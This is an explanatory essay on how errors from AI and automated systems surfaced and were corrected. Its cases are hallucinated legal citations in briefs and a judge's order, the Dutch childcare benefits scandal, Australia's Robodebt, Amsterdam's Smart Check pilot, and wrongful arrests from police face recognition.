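In February 2026 Affable Avenue lost its case because of its lawyer's invented citations. The toy company Flycatcher had sued it and many other sellers for trademark infringement and related claims. Affable's lawyer, Steven Feldman, filed a brief on 20 June 2025 asking the court to dismiss the case. Judge Failla described what followed in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*.

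Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed Feldman a list of errors in the brief. Feldman did not withdraw the brief. He asked MacMull to check a new draft, but MacMull refused and wrote to the court. MacMull had found at least 13 cases that did not exist and eight real ones that did not contain the words Feldman had quoted.

Failla ordered Feldman to explain himself. Feldman's answer invoked the scribes of the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal and included a quotation attributed to *Mata v. Avianca* that was not in the decision but came from a law firm's article about the case. In August, two weeks before a hearing on sanctions, he submitted another brief that cited an invented decision, *Himmelstein v. Comcast of the D.C.*, although he had cited the correct *Himmelstein* case in an earlier letter.

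At the hearing, Failla said that a quarter of the cases in the first brief did not exist, and Feldman corrected her to "fourteen out of 60". He testified that three rounds of AI review had introduced the false citations and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla did not believe him and concluded that he had used AI to generate the citations and had never properly verified them. The case is therefore poor evidence of how well AI citation checkers work. Feldman admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself, and Failla pointed out that he would have broken the rules even if his story were true, because lawyers must read the cases they cite.

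On 5 February 2026 Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a ruling on the strength of its defence. She left the amount of damages for later. She called the judgment an extraordinary step and justified it by the bad faith of Affable's lawyer, Feldman, and his repeated errors after clear warnings. American law generally holds clients to what their lawyers do, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy is presumably to sue Feldman for malpractice.

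### False quotations from real cases

A search for the case names would have caught the 14 fabrications in *Flycatcher*, but almost none of the errors in a brief that Heather Hersh filed with the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact in the brief. The cases were real, and most of the quotations sounded like something a judge might write. One supposedly came from the opposing side's brief.

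Elrod observed that hallucinations now often take the form of invented quotations attributed to real decisions. Anyone who looks up the citation finds a real decision on a related subject, and must read it or search its text to discover that the quoted sentence is missing.

Hersh was appealing a penalty that a lower court had imposed on a colleague for failing to investigate a client's claims before suing. The Fifth Circuit had already set that penalty aside, so her side did not lose the appeal over the false quotations. When the judges asked about them, Hersh first replied that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the websites she named and found none of the quotations. They fined her $2,500, and Elrod wrote that the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more forthcoming.

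### A judge's order with invented facts

In April 2025 Mississippi passed a law that bans diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes in public schools and universities and restricts discussion of a list of "divisive concepts". Teachers, students, parents and activist groups sued. On 20 July District Judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, which stopped the state from enforcing the law while he considered the case.

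PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a column hostile to Wingate, quotes the Fifth Circuit's later list of errors in the judge's order. The order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, misquoted the law, and relied on declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part. It also contained claims that the law had already ended programmes at three colleges, though the programmes were apparently fictitious.

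Lawyers on both sides noticed the mistakes, according to *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (Magnolia Tribune, 2025). The state's lawyers asked for a correction, and the plaintiffs did not object. On 23 July Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view. He later called the mistakes "clerical". *Mississippi Judge Won't Explain TRO Errors In Suit Over DEI* (Smith, 2025) reports that he ruled the court had no obligation to explain them. The replacement still cited a nonexistent decision from another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. In August Wingate issued a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law, and made the replacement order part of it by reference.

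Wingate explained himself only after Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him in October. In his reply, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to summarise public documents in the case, and that his staff had published an early draft by mistake. Drafts in his office normally went through several levels of review, but this one had not. That may explain the first order, but it is harder to reconcile with the second, which he issued after the parties had warned him. The second order still contained an invented case, which his letter does not mention.

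### What the appeals court objected to

On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the lawsuit to a different judge. The panel criticised both the invented material and Wingate's legal reasoning, but only the invented material clearly involves AI.

The legal criticisms, described by Stieber (2026) in *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use*, were that Wingate had cited only two cases to conclude that the law violated the First Amendment and had dismissed the test that the Supreme Court set out in *Moody*. That test requires a judge to work out everything the law covers and then ask whether its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. The panel said that Wingate had assumed a violation because the plaintiffs believed that certain books and programmes were at risk. A judge could make that mistake without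 using AI, and it would have been a reason to overturn the injunction even if every fact in the first order had been true.

The invented facts mattered more to the decision to assign a new judge. In passages that National Law Review (2026) quotes, the panel noted that Wingate had deleted the false facts but had not explained why the order should stand without them. The panel took this as a possible sign that he would struggle to set aside his earlier view. It added that embarrassment might tempt him to prove he had been right all along.

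At the hearing in August, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Rob McDuff, argued that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). Nobody has shown that it did, but this defence is weaker than it sounds. The order falsely claimed that the law had already shut down programmes at three colleges, which would give a judge a reason to act quickly. If Wingate relied on those claims, he should have reconsidered the result once he learned that they were false, and if he did not, it is hard to see why they were in the order.

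The panel also suggested that perhaps, "being charitable", Wingate's "AI agent" had manipulated the law. This reads as a jibe rather than a finding. Wingate had described a much narrower use of AI, and poor legal reasoning does not prove that AI wrote it.

The order with the invented facts was in force for three days, and the injunction lasted about 14 months. Wingate might have issued the same injunction even if the first order had been accurate, so the whole 14 months cannot be blamed on a clerk's use of Perplexity. Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports that, after the appeals court ruled, the plaintiffs had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and that the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused one.

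### How a false statement could become precedent

Lawyers cite judges' decisions as authority in later cases, whereas a brief is only one side's argument. Wingate said one reason he removed his first order was that he did not want anyone to think they could cite it. But a court that hides a faulty order also hides the evidence people need to judge how serious the fault was. The Fifth Circuit thanked the state for supplying a copy, because Wingate had kept the original from public view.

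Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, admitted at the same time as Wingate that his staff had used generative AI to draft a faulty order in an unrelated case. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists fake quotations attributed to defendants among the errors in the two judges' orders. If a lawyer in another lawsuit copied such a quotation from a judge's opinion, an ordinary citation check would find nothing wrong, because the opinion is real and the lawyer cited it accurately. Even if the judge withdrew the opinion, the quotation would stay in the lawyer's brief until somebody noticed where it came from. The four steps from the machine's error to the institution's would then begin again in a new case, with a judge as the apparent source.

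Something like this happened on a small scale in *Mata*, when the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of ChatGPT's invented cases among the authorities in their brief. They quickly noticed and corrected the mistake. Castel also worried that someone might defy a genuine ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

### Who notices, and what it costs

In all four cases, someone outside the office that made the error was the one to expose it.

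| Document | Who raised the problem | Time after filing |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, response to the motion to dismiss | Opposing lawyers | 2 weeks |
| *Flycatcher*, first brief | A co-defendant's lawyer | 2 days |
| *Fletcher*, reply brief | Appeals judges | About 3 months |
| Mississippi, first restraining order | Lawyers for the state | Within 3 days |

Opposing lawyers are good at catching these errors because they have a reason to doubt the other side's authorities and can look them up in public records. In the Mississippi lawsuit, they knew the case well enough to recognise people who had nothing to do with it. Errors took longest to detect in *Fletcher*, where they were subtler and appeared in a reply brief. That is normally the last brief before the judges decide, so the other side cannot respond to it.

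These safeguards weaken when nobody on the other side has the time or skill to check. That is probably common in disputes between people without lawyers, and errors that neither side catches never reach Charlotin's list. Lawyers on opposite sides may also get the same errors if they use the same research tool. An error can also outlast the first correction. The Fourth Circuit case in Wingate's replacement order was still part of the injunction when the Fifth Circuit ruled 15 months later.

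Someone can invent a citation in seconds, but disproving one takes much longer. Castel wrote that the opposing party has to expose the invention, the court loses time for other cases, and the client may lose arguments that real precedents would have supported. In *Flycatcher*, MacMull exchanged emails with Feldman for several days and wrote twice to the court, and Failla issued several orders, held a hearing and wrote a 33-page opinion. She allowed MacMull to apply for his fees, which would make Feldman cover some of the expense he caused.

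Judges face different consequences from lawyers. Feldman's client lost its case and Hersh paid a fine, whereas Judge Wingate had one lawsuit removed from his docket. He wrote that he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct but did not say what action he took.

### Whether a duty to check is enough

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring lawyers and people representing themselves to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked the text it produced. Many commenters replied that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate documents, and the court decided against the rule. In *Fletcher*, Elrod wrote that the existing rules were well equipped to handle such cases, but that the problem was "getting worse—not better". These statements can both be true, because the rules allow a court to punish a lawyer once somebody has noticed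 the error but do not ensure that anybody will.

Repeat offences are the best evidence that a duty alone is not enough. Feldman filed two more false citations after MacMull exposed the first set. In June 2025 a magistrate judge found that Hersh had acted recklessly in another lawsuit, but did not fine her because he trusted that she had learned her lesson. She filed the *Fletcher* brief a few months later. Elrod did not say whether the earlier lawsuit involved AI. In an earlier copy of Charlotin's list, the January 2026 entries include two people representing themselves who were listed for the second time in the same lawsuit. They have no law licence to lose, though courts can still order them to pay costs.

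A certificate might have made Schwartz more careful in 2023, because he did not know that ChatGPT could invent a case. It would probably not have stopped Feldman, who had signed each time even though a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry under federal rules. But we can learn little about lawyers in general from repeat offenders, because lawyers who check their citations for fear of a penalty never appear in a list of hallucinations.

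Judges have also offered leniency to lawyers who admit their errors. Castel and Elrod both indicated that candour would have helped. According to Vaquill AI, so did the Ninth Circuit in June 2026, when it suspended two lawyers for six months in *Lnu v. Blanche*. This gives lawyers a good reason to correct an error that someone has found, but less reason to look for errors that nobody has mentioned.

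The specialist research tools that lawyers pay for can also hallucinate. Many use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software finds relevant documents in a legal database and an LLM then writes an answer based on them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that such tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. If these are rates per question and the errors are independent, a lawyer who asks ten questions has an 84 per cent chance of at least one hallucination at the lower rate and a 98 per cent chance at the higher one. Companies update these products often, so the figures may not describe the tools lawyers use now.

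According to Vaquill AI, a lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the Sixth Circuit warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted providers. Of the 117 American entries that involve lawyers and identify the tool used, about 30 to 40 list a product sold to the legal profession. These counts can't be used to compare the risk of such products with that of ChatGPT, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each.

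Specialist tools complicate the duty to check, because lawyers also use them to do the checking. In *Gharavi v. Google*, a lawyer's declaration cited a nonexistent Wisconsin criminal case that came from Bloomberg Law. The judge refused to impose sanctions, finding that the lawyer had relied on Bloomberg and made an honest mistake. The citation-checking tool in Wingate's office uses AI, although he says that clerks verify its results. Checking a citation against the original decision is most useful because it avoids repeating an error in the software.

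Neals has responded by forbidding his clerks and interns to draft opinions with AI and by adding several levels of review. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft independently, with every cited case printed from Westlaw and attached. The printouts should expose invented cases like the Fourth Circuit one, because Westlaw would have no decision to print, but they will expose a false quotation from a real decision only if the second clerk reads them.

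## Automated fraud and debt decisions in welfare systems

People who receive a demand from a benefits office often have no lawyer and cannot see how the office calculated the sum. This makes an error harder for them to catch than an invented case in a court filing, which the opposing lawyer has the skill and a reason to look up. Automated systems contributed to national scandals over such demands in the Netherlands and Australia, and both states took years to put things right.

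### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a benefit towards the cost of childcare. It used a risk classification model to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), this algorithmic system scored applications by their risk of inaccuracy. A civil servant did additional checks on applications with high scores. Parents can get a figure wrong without being dishonest. Yet the authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

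Nationality was one of the model's inputs. The tax authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for more than 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The Dutch data protection regulator called this processing unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the authority €2.75 million (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). Amnesty found that the authority had not assessed human rights risks before using the model (DutchNews, 2021).

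Poorer families were more likely to get high scores. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* cites an investigation by the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which found that households with incomes below €20,000 received 82.3 per cent of the 1,000 highest scores. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all applicants had incomes that low. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights made a better comparison by analysing every application from 2014 and 2018. According to NL Times, the institute found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face some form of supervision.

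Unequal checking can make a group look less honest than it is. Suppose one application in ten contains a mistake, whatever the parents' background, and officials check 200 of 1,000 parents of foreign descent but 100 of 1,000 parents of Dutch descent. They will find about 20 mistakes among the parents of foreign descent and 10 among the others. Anyone who looks only at those totals, or trains a model on them, may conclude that foreign descent is a sign of risk.

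The score determined which parents officials checked, not how much they had to repay. One mother's case shows how the demands grew, whether or not the model had selected her. *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated Dutch news site De Dagelijkse Standaard, describes the court judgment in her case. For eight benefit years between 2007 and 2017, the tax authority reclaimed, offset or withheld a total of more than €200,000, some of it rightly. It also took money from her housing and healthcare benefits to cover the debt. In 2017 it began seizing part of her wages, which left her €1,359 a month out of about €3,718 before tax. The seizure lasted until 2022. She said she had lost her home twice, which the state did not dispute.

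A parliamentary inquiry into the affair found in February 2024 that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had helped create a hype. Its chairman, Michiel van Nispen, said that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights". On these findings, much of the blame lies with policy rather than software. If officials had checked applications fairly and asked parents only for money they owed, a biased model would still have led to more checks on some families than on others, but it would not have ruined them.

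### Compensation in 2026

About 69,000 people applied for compensation before the deadline at the end of 2023, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), an announcement on the Dutch government's website, states that every recognised parent receives at least €30,000. By February 2026 the government had completed every full assessment, though about 7,400 parents were objecting to theirs.

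Parents who lost a home, a job or their health can claim additional compensation. About 19,000 had applied by March 2026, and the state had paid 3,300 (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). Another 9,000 or so were waiting for a committee that calculates actual losses. The committee would have needed 15 years to deal with them all, so the government asked them to choose one of two quicker routes. In September, one of these routes was handling about 300 claims a month but needed to handle at least 675 to meet the government's target for the end of 2027 (Hart van Nederland, *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, 2026).

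The courts are still deciding who else the state must compensate. On 25 November 2026 the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harming the three children of the mother whose wages it had seized. The state had argued that the €6,000 to €8,000 each child had received under a standard scheme was enough. The court considered the family's case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on the judgment. A week later three MPs put questions to the government about the judgment (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

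### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, applied a fixed rule, with no learning from data and no risk score. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights of a longer period, usually treating it as steady pay. It then compared the result with the income the person had reported while on benefits. The Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) explains that a person who could not account for the difference then owed a debt.

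The rule fails because benefits depend on what someone earns each fortnight. In an invented example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and truthfully reports no income for the other half. While she is out of work, she receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 in that fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

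| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Income assumed by averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on assumed income | none claimed | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

An income of A$1,000 would reduce her benefit by half of A$800, from A$600 to A$200. The system therefore calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights and asks her to repay A$5,200. She owes nothing, and both the tax record and her own reports were correct.

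Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages, but many recipients did not have steady wages. Professor Whiteford's article in The Conversation about his expert report to the inquiry, *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, points out that averaging suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Whiteford recalls warning about the practice in 2017 and thinking at the time that "they can’t possibly have done that".

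The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It deducted money from benefits, took tax refunds and recovered money from bank accounts. Some of these people did owe money. The later settlement has a category for people whose debts, once officials recalculated them properly, were at least as large as the sums already collected. But the government had no legal basis for a debt based on averaging alone.

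### Warnings that did not stop the scheme

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services expressed concern that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. It promised savings as part of a package worth A$1.7 billion over five years.

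In its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that an official, Mark Withnell, had deliberately misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015 while they were preparing that proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 inquiry into the scheme. The commission called both acts serious corrupt conduct, but did not refer either person for prosecution because much of the evidence was inadmissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the four other people it investigated.

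The first court settlement came before most of this was public. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Murphy (2021) approved about A$112 million for the victims and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". He saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" should usually be preferred to a conspiracy as an explanation. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the victims' lawyers had never seen. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a description that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

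The documents gave victims grounds to claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. On 23 June 2026 Beach set aside the 2021 settlement orders and approved a new settlement, which provides up to A$475 million in additional compensation. People who paid money towards debts based wholly on averaging, or who paid more than they owed, can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. Those who paid nothing, or no more than they owed, can get A$1,000 if they show that the government's claim harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead submit evidence for an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March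 2027, and individual ones from mid-2028.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion. This includes A$1.76 billion in cancelled or refunded debts. The government had collected only A$751 million of that, so about A$1 billion of the total is money it demanded but never received.

### Proving that a debt does not exist

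Robodebt left welfare recipients to catch the system's mistakes. A solicitor quoted by LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, said the scheme shifted the burden of proving whether a debt existed from the government's benefits agency to recipients. The debts went back years, and people had to look for old payslips and bank statements to disprove them, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

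Requiring people to disprove a debt affects both how many false debts go uncorrected and what the institution learns about them. Suppose a benefits office sends 1,000 false demands and 300 people can find the papers to refute them. The other 700 debts stand. If the office treats silence as proof that its calculation was right, it will record an error rate of 30 per cent, although all 1,000 demands were false. Its error count is most likely to miss people who have moved house, are ill or cannot face the correspondence.

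Dutch parents had a similar difficulty. According to DutchNews, Amnesty concluded that the tax authority's lack of transparency had driven them into a "vortex" of bureaucratic and opaque legal procedures. Parents who do not know why the authority suspects them cannot easily work out which documents would clear them.

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, rejected income averaging in numerous cases, but these rulings corrected only the debts of the Australians who had appealed, and the department kept using the method for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the tribunal's successor publish its first decisions on important welfare questions, and that the benefits agency bring such decisions to the attention of its senior officials.

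The commission also recommended a clear way to have automated decisions reviewed, plain explanations of how they work, access to the algorithms for independent experts, and a public body with the power to audit automated decisions. Expert access is a promising safeguard against this sort of error, because an expert who saw the averaging rule could have spotted the flaw without examining anyone's payslips. It would have been less effective against the officials who already had legal advice and left that advice out of the Cabinet proposal.

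### Whether caseworkers do better

Defenders of automation point out that caseworkers also make mistakes and have prejudices. They argue that a model at least applies the same method to everyone, and that an auditor can test it on thousands of cases.

The Dutch compensation scheme partly supports the claim about human error. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, each of whom received €30,000 or more (Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026)). If they are right, nearly half of the 43,000 recognised parents did not qualify, and the mistakes cost at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings about this too, and real victims waited longer for help. The mistakes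 did at least benefit the parents who were wrongly recognised, and the ministry is not asking them to repay the money.

The Institute for Human Rights' figures do not show whether the Dutch model was more biased than the officials, because its average covers several kinds of supervision and selection by the model was only one of them. A proper comparison would have caseworkers and a model judge the same applications independently. Investigators would then examine every application that either had flagged, plus a random sample of the rest to check for cases both had missed.

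Robodebt allows a rougher comparison, of scale rather than accuracy. Before the scheme, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand, according to the Royal Commission text in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, a legal blog post (barnoldlaw, 2023). At that rate, even if they had got every file wrong, they would have made fewer than 90,000 mistakes in the time Robodebt produced unlawful debts for 433,000 people. The department had wanted to process many more cases. Another part of the commission's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, gives a figure of 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Officers would have needed about 43 years to review them at the old pace.

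Speed would have been an advantage if the rule had been sound. Slow manual work limits the damage from a bad rule and gives people time to complain before the office has sent out hundreds of thousands of demands. Averaging also gave wrong results for people with irregular earnings in the same way each time, so the errors were correlated.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam wanted to use a model to screen welfare applications without repeating the childcare affair. According to Trouw, a Dutch newspaper that investigated the project with other journalists, the city set out to avoid secrecy and bias. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes how the model, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score based on municipal records, including addresses, family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims. The city assessed the model's effects on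 privacy and human rights.

Smart Check was meant to replace only the first screening, in which staff pick out applications that may contain mistakes. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that examined the model, a flagged application went to an investigator. A wrong flag could therefore lead to an intrusive and unnecessary investigation, but the applicant did not automatically lose the benefit or owe money, so in that respect the burden of proof stayed with the city.

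Some critics objected to the whole idea. By February 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate, had informally advised the city for nearly two years. He told Braun, Geiger and Guo that he almost fell off his chair when he heard that the city planned to assess every welfare application with an algorithm (*L'expérience de l'aide sociale basée sur l'IA*, 2025).

The city tested whether the model treated some groups unfairly. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's summary, reports that the model used 15 criteria not considered sensitive, but at first unfairly targeted migrants and men. Leaving nationality out of a model does not prevent such bias, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Amnesty gives the example of postal codes, which may correlate with nationality or ethnicity, and Smart Check used addresses.

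The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. The revised model unfairly targeted Dutch nationals and women instead. Reweighting corrects a pattern in old records, but new applicants may not follow that pattern, and a correction for one group may affect others. Amsterdam abandoned the model, and the *Researchworthiness* entry in the government's Algorithm Register gives September 2023 as its end date.

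Amsterdam's pilot shows that good intentions and careful design were not enough to make the selection fair. Ending the pilot did not make it fair either, because the work went back to staff, who may have biases of their own that are harder to measure. The Digital Speaker goes too far in taking the pilot as proof that algorithms discriminate faster and with greater confidence. Amsterdam looked for bias, found it and stopped, whereas the Dutch tax authority kept nationality records for four years after it should have deleted them.

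Benefit recipients have reasons to be wary even of a well-designed system. The Max Planck researchers found that offering a hypothetical right of appeal raised people's trust in AI welfare decisions only slightly and did not overcome the basic opposition of those affected. A right of appeal might not have reassured Australians who won their cases at the tribunal either, since Robodebt continued despite those rulings.

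## Police face recognition and the legal duty to keep a human in charge

American police have wrongly arrested more than a dozen people after face-recognition software suggested them as suspects. Like Amsterdam's Smart Check, this software only suggests whom to investigate, and several of the departments involved had written rules against treating a suggestion as an identification. The European Union (EU) goes further by legally requiring human oversight of such systems. Both kinds of rule rely on somebody recognising a wrong suggestion, which becomes harder once the suggestion has influenced the rest of the evidence.

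### From a photo to a suspect

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a template, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares it with the template of every photo in a database. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the officer receives a list of the highest-scoring photos. The American Civil Liberties Union describes the process in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in a Florida wrongful-arrest case. The list may contain dozens or even hundreds of faces, and the right person may be far down it. If the database has no photo of that person, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

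The chance that two photos show the same person depends on how many other people look alike as well as on the similarity score, so a score of 93 per cent does not mean a 93 per cent chance of a correct match. A large database contains many lookalikes. FACES, a system that the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, runs for agencies across the state, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If every photo showed a different person, and one unrelated photo in a million resembled the culprit closely enough to pass a given score, a search would return about 38 innocent people. If the culprit's photo also passed, a person picked at random from the list would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of being the culprit.

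An investigator therefore needs other evidence to choose between the candidates. But an investigator who receives a single name and a percentage may not realise there were other candidates.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, twice asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The following August, police arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Most details of the case are allegations from the ACLU's complaint on Dillon's behalf. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office declined to comment because of the lawsuit, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

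An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell searched local booking photos and the sex offender registry without success, then sent pictures of the man to neighbouring agencies.

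On 15 December James Walters, a sergeant at the sheriff's office, replied by email. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the software had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The complaint alleges that Walters did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search had returned, or that the pictures were poor. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports that the Pinellas office has since responded to the lawsuit by saying its system's results are never "matches".

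O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Dillon recalls O'Connell replying that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced that Dillon was the man in the footage. In January an analyst checked automatic licence-plate readers for Dillon's two vehicles and found no trace of either in the county around the date of the crime. This gave O'Connell another reason for doubt, though it doesn't prove that Dillon stayed at home, because the readers cannot cover every road.

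On 10 January an officer showed the manager six photos, including Dillon's. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". She had been busy on the night of the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl. Police never showed the girl any photos.

O'Connell's file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July, when he requested an arrest warrant. The application cited the 93 per cent match and the manager's choice, but omitted the licence-plate search, the telephone call, how far away Dillon lived and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. More than two months after the arrest, prosecutors dropped the charges because Dillon's lawyer had shown that Dillon was at work on the day in question, according to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial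 Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026).

### Why the line-up added so little

In a photo line-up, police place the suspect's picture among "fillers", pictures of people they know to be innocent. The complaint alleges that officers chose five fillers who looked like Dillon. The software had selected Dillon because he resembled the man in the footage. If both are true, Dillon probably looked more like the culprit than any of the fillers did, even though he was innocent.

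A witness's identification is weaker evidence when the software may have found an innocent lookalike. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a witness picks the real culprit 60 per cent of the time when his photo is there, and picks an innocent suspect who only roughly fits the description 10 per cent of the time. If guilt and innocence seemed equally likely beforehand, the witness's choice raises the probability of guilt to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86 per cent. If an innocent suspect would instead be a lookalike found by the software, whom the witness would pick 50 per cent of the time, the same choice raises the probability only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55 per cent.

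The ACLU argues that the manager's choice merely repeated the software's error. This is slightly too strong, because she could have rejected all six photos, and she remembered the man from several visits. But the warrant application presented her choice and the software's result as if each supported the other. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, usefully proposes setting aside the algorithm's suggestion and asking what independent evidence still connects the person to the crime. In Dillon's case no such evidence remains, because the search was the only reason his photo was in the line-up.

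### How many wrongful arrests

By 10 June 2026 the ACLU had counted 15 people, including Dillon, whom American police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error (ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026)). In more than half of these cases, a witness had picked the wrong person from a photo line-up. In January 2025 the number of known wrongful arrests was at least eight, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025), an AI-generated summary of a Washington Post report.

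At least one more case has emerged since June. Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, spent about two weeks in custody in January 2025 over a bad cheque in Florence, Kentucky, a state absent from the ACLU's list. Biometric Update describes another arrest in Jacksonville, in which a sex offender had sent an undercover officer photos taken from a stranger's Facebook page. The software led police to the man in the photos, who had nothing to do with the crime. The total is therefore 16, or 17 counting correct matches that lead police to the wrong person.

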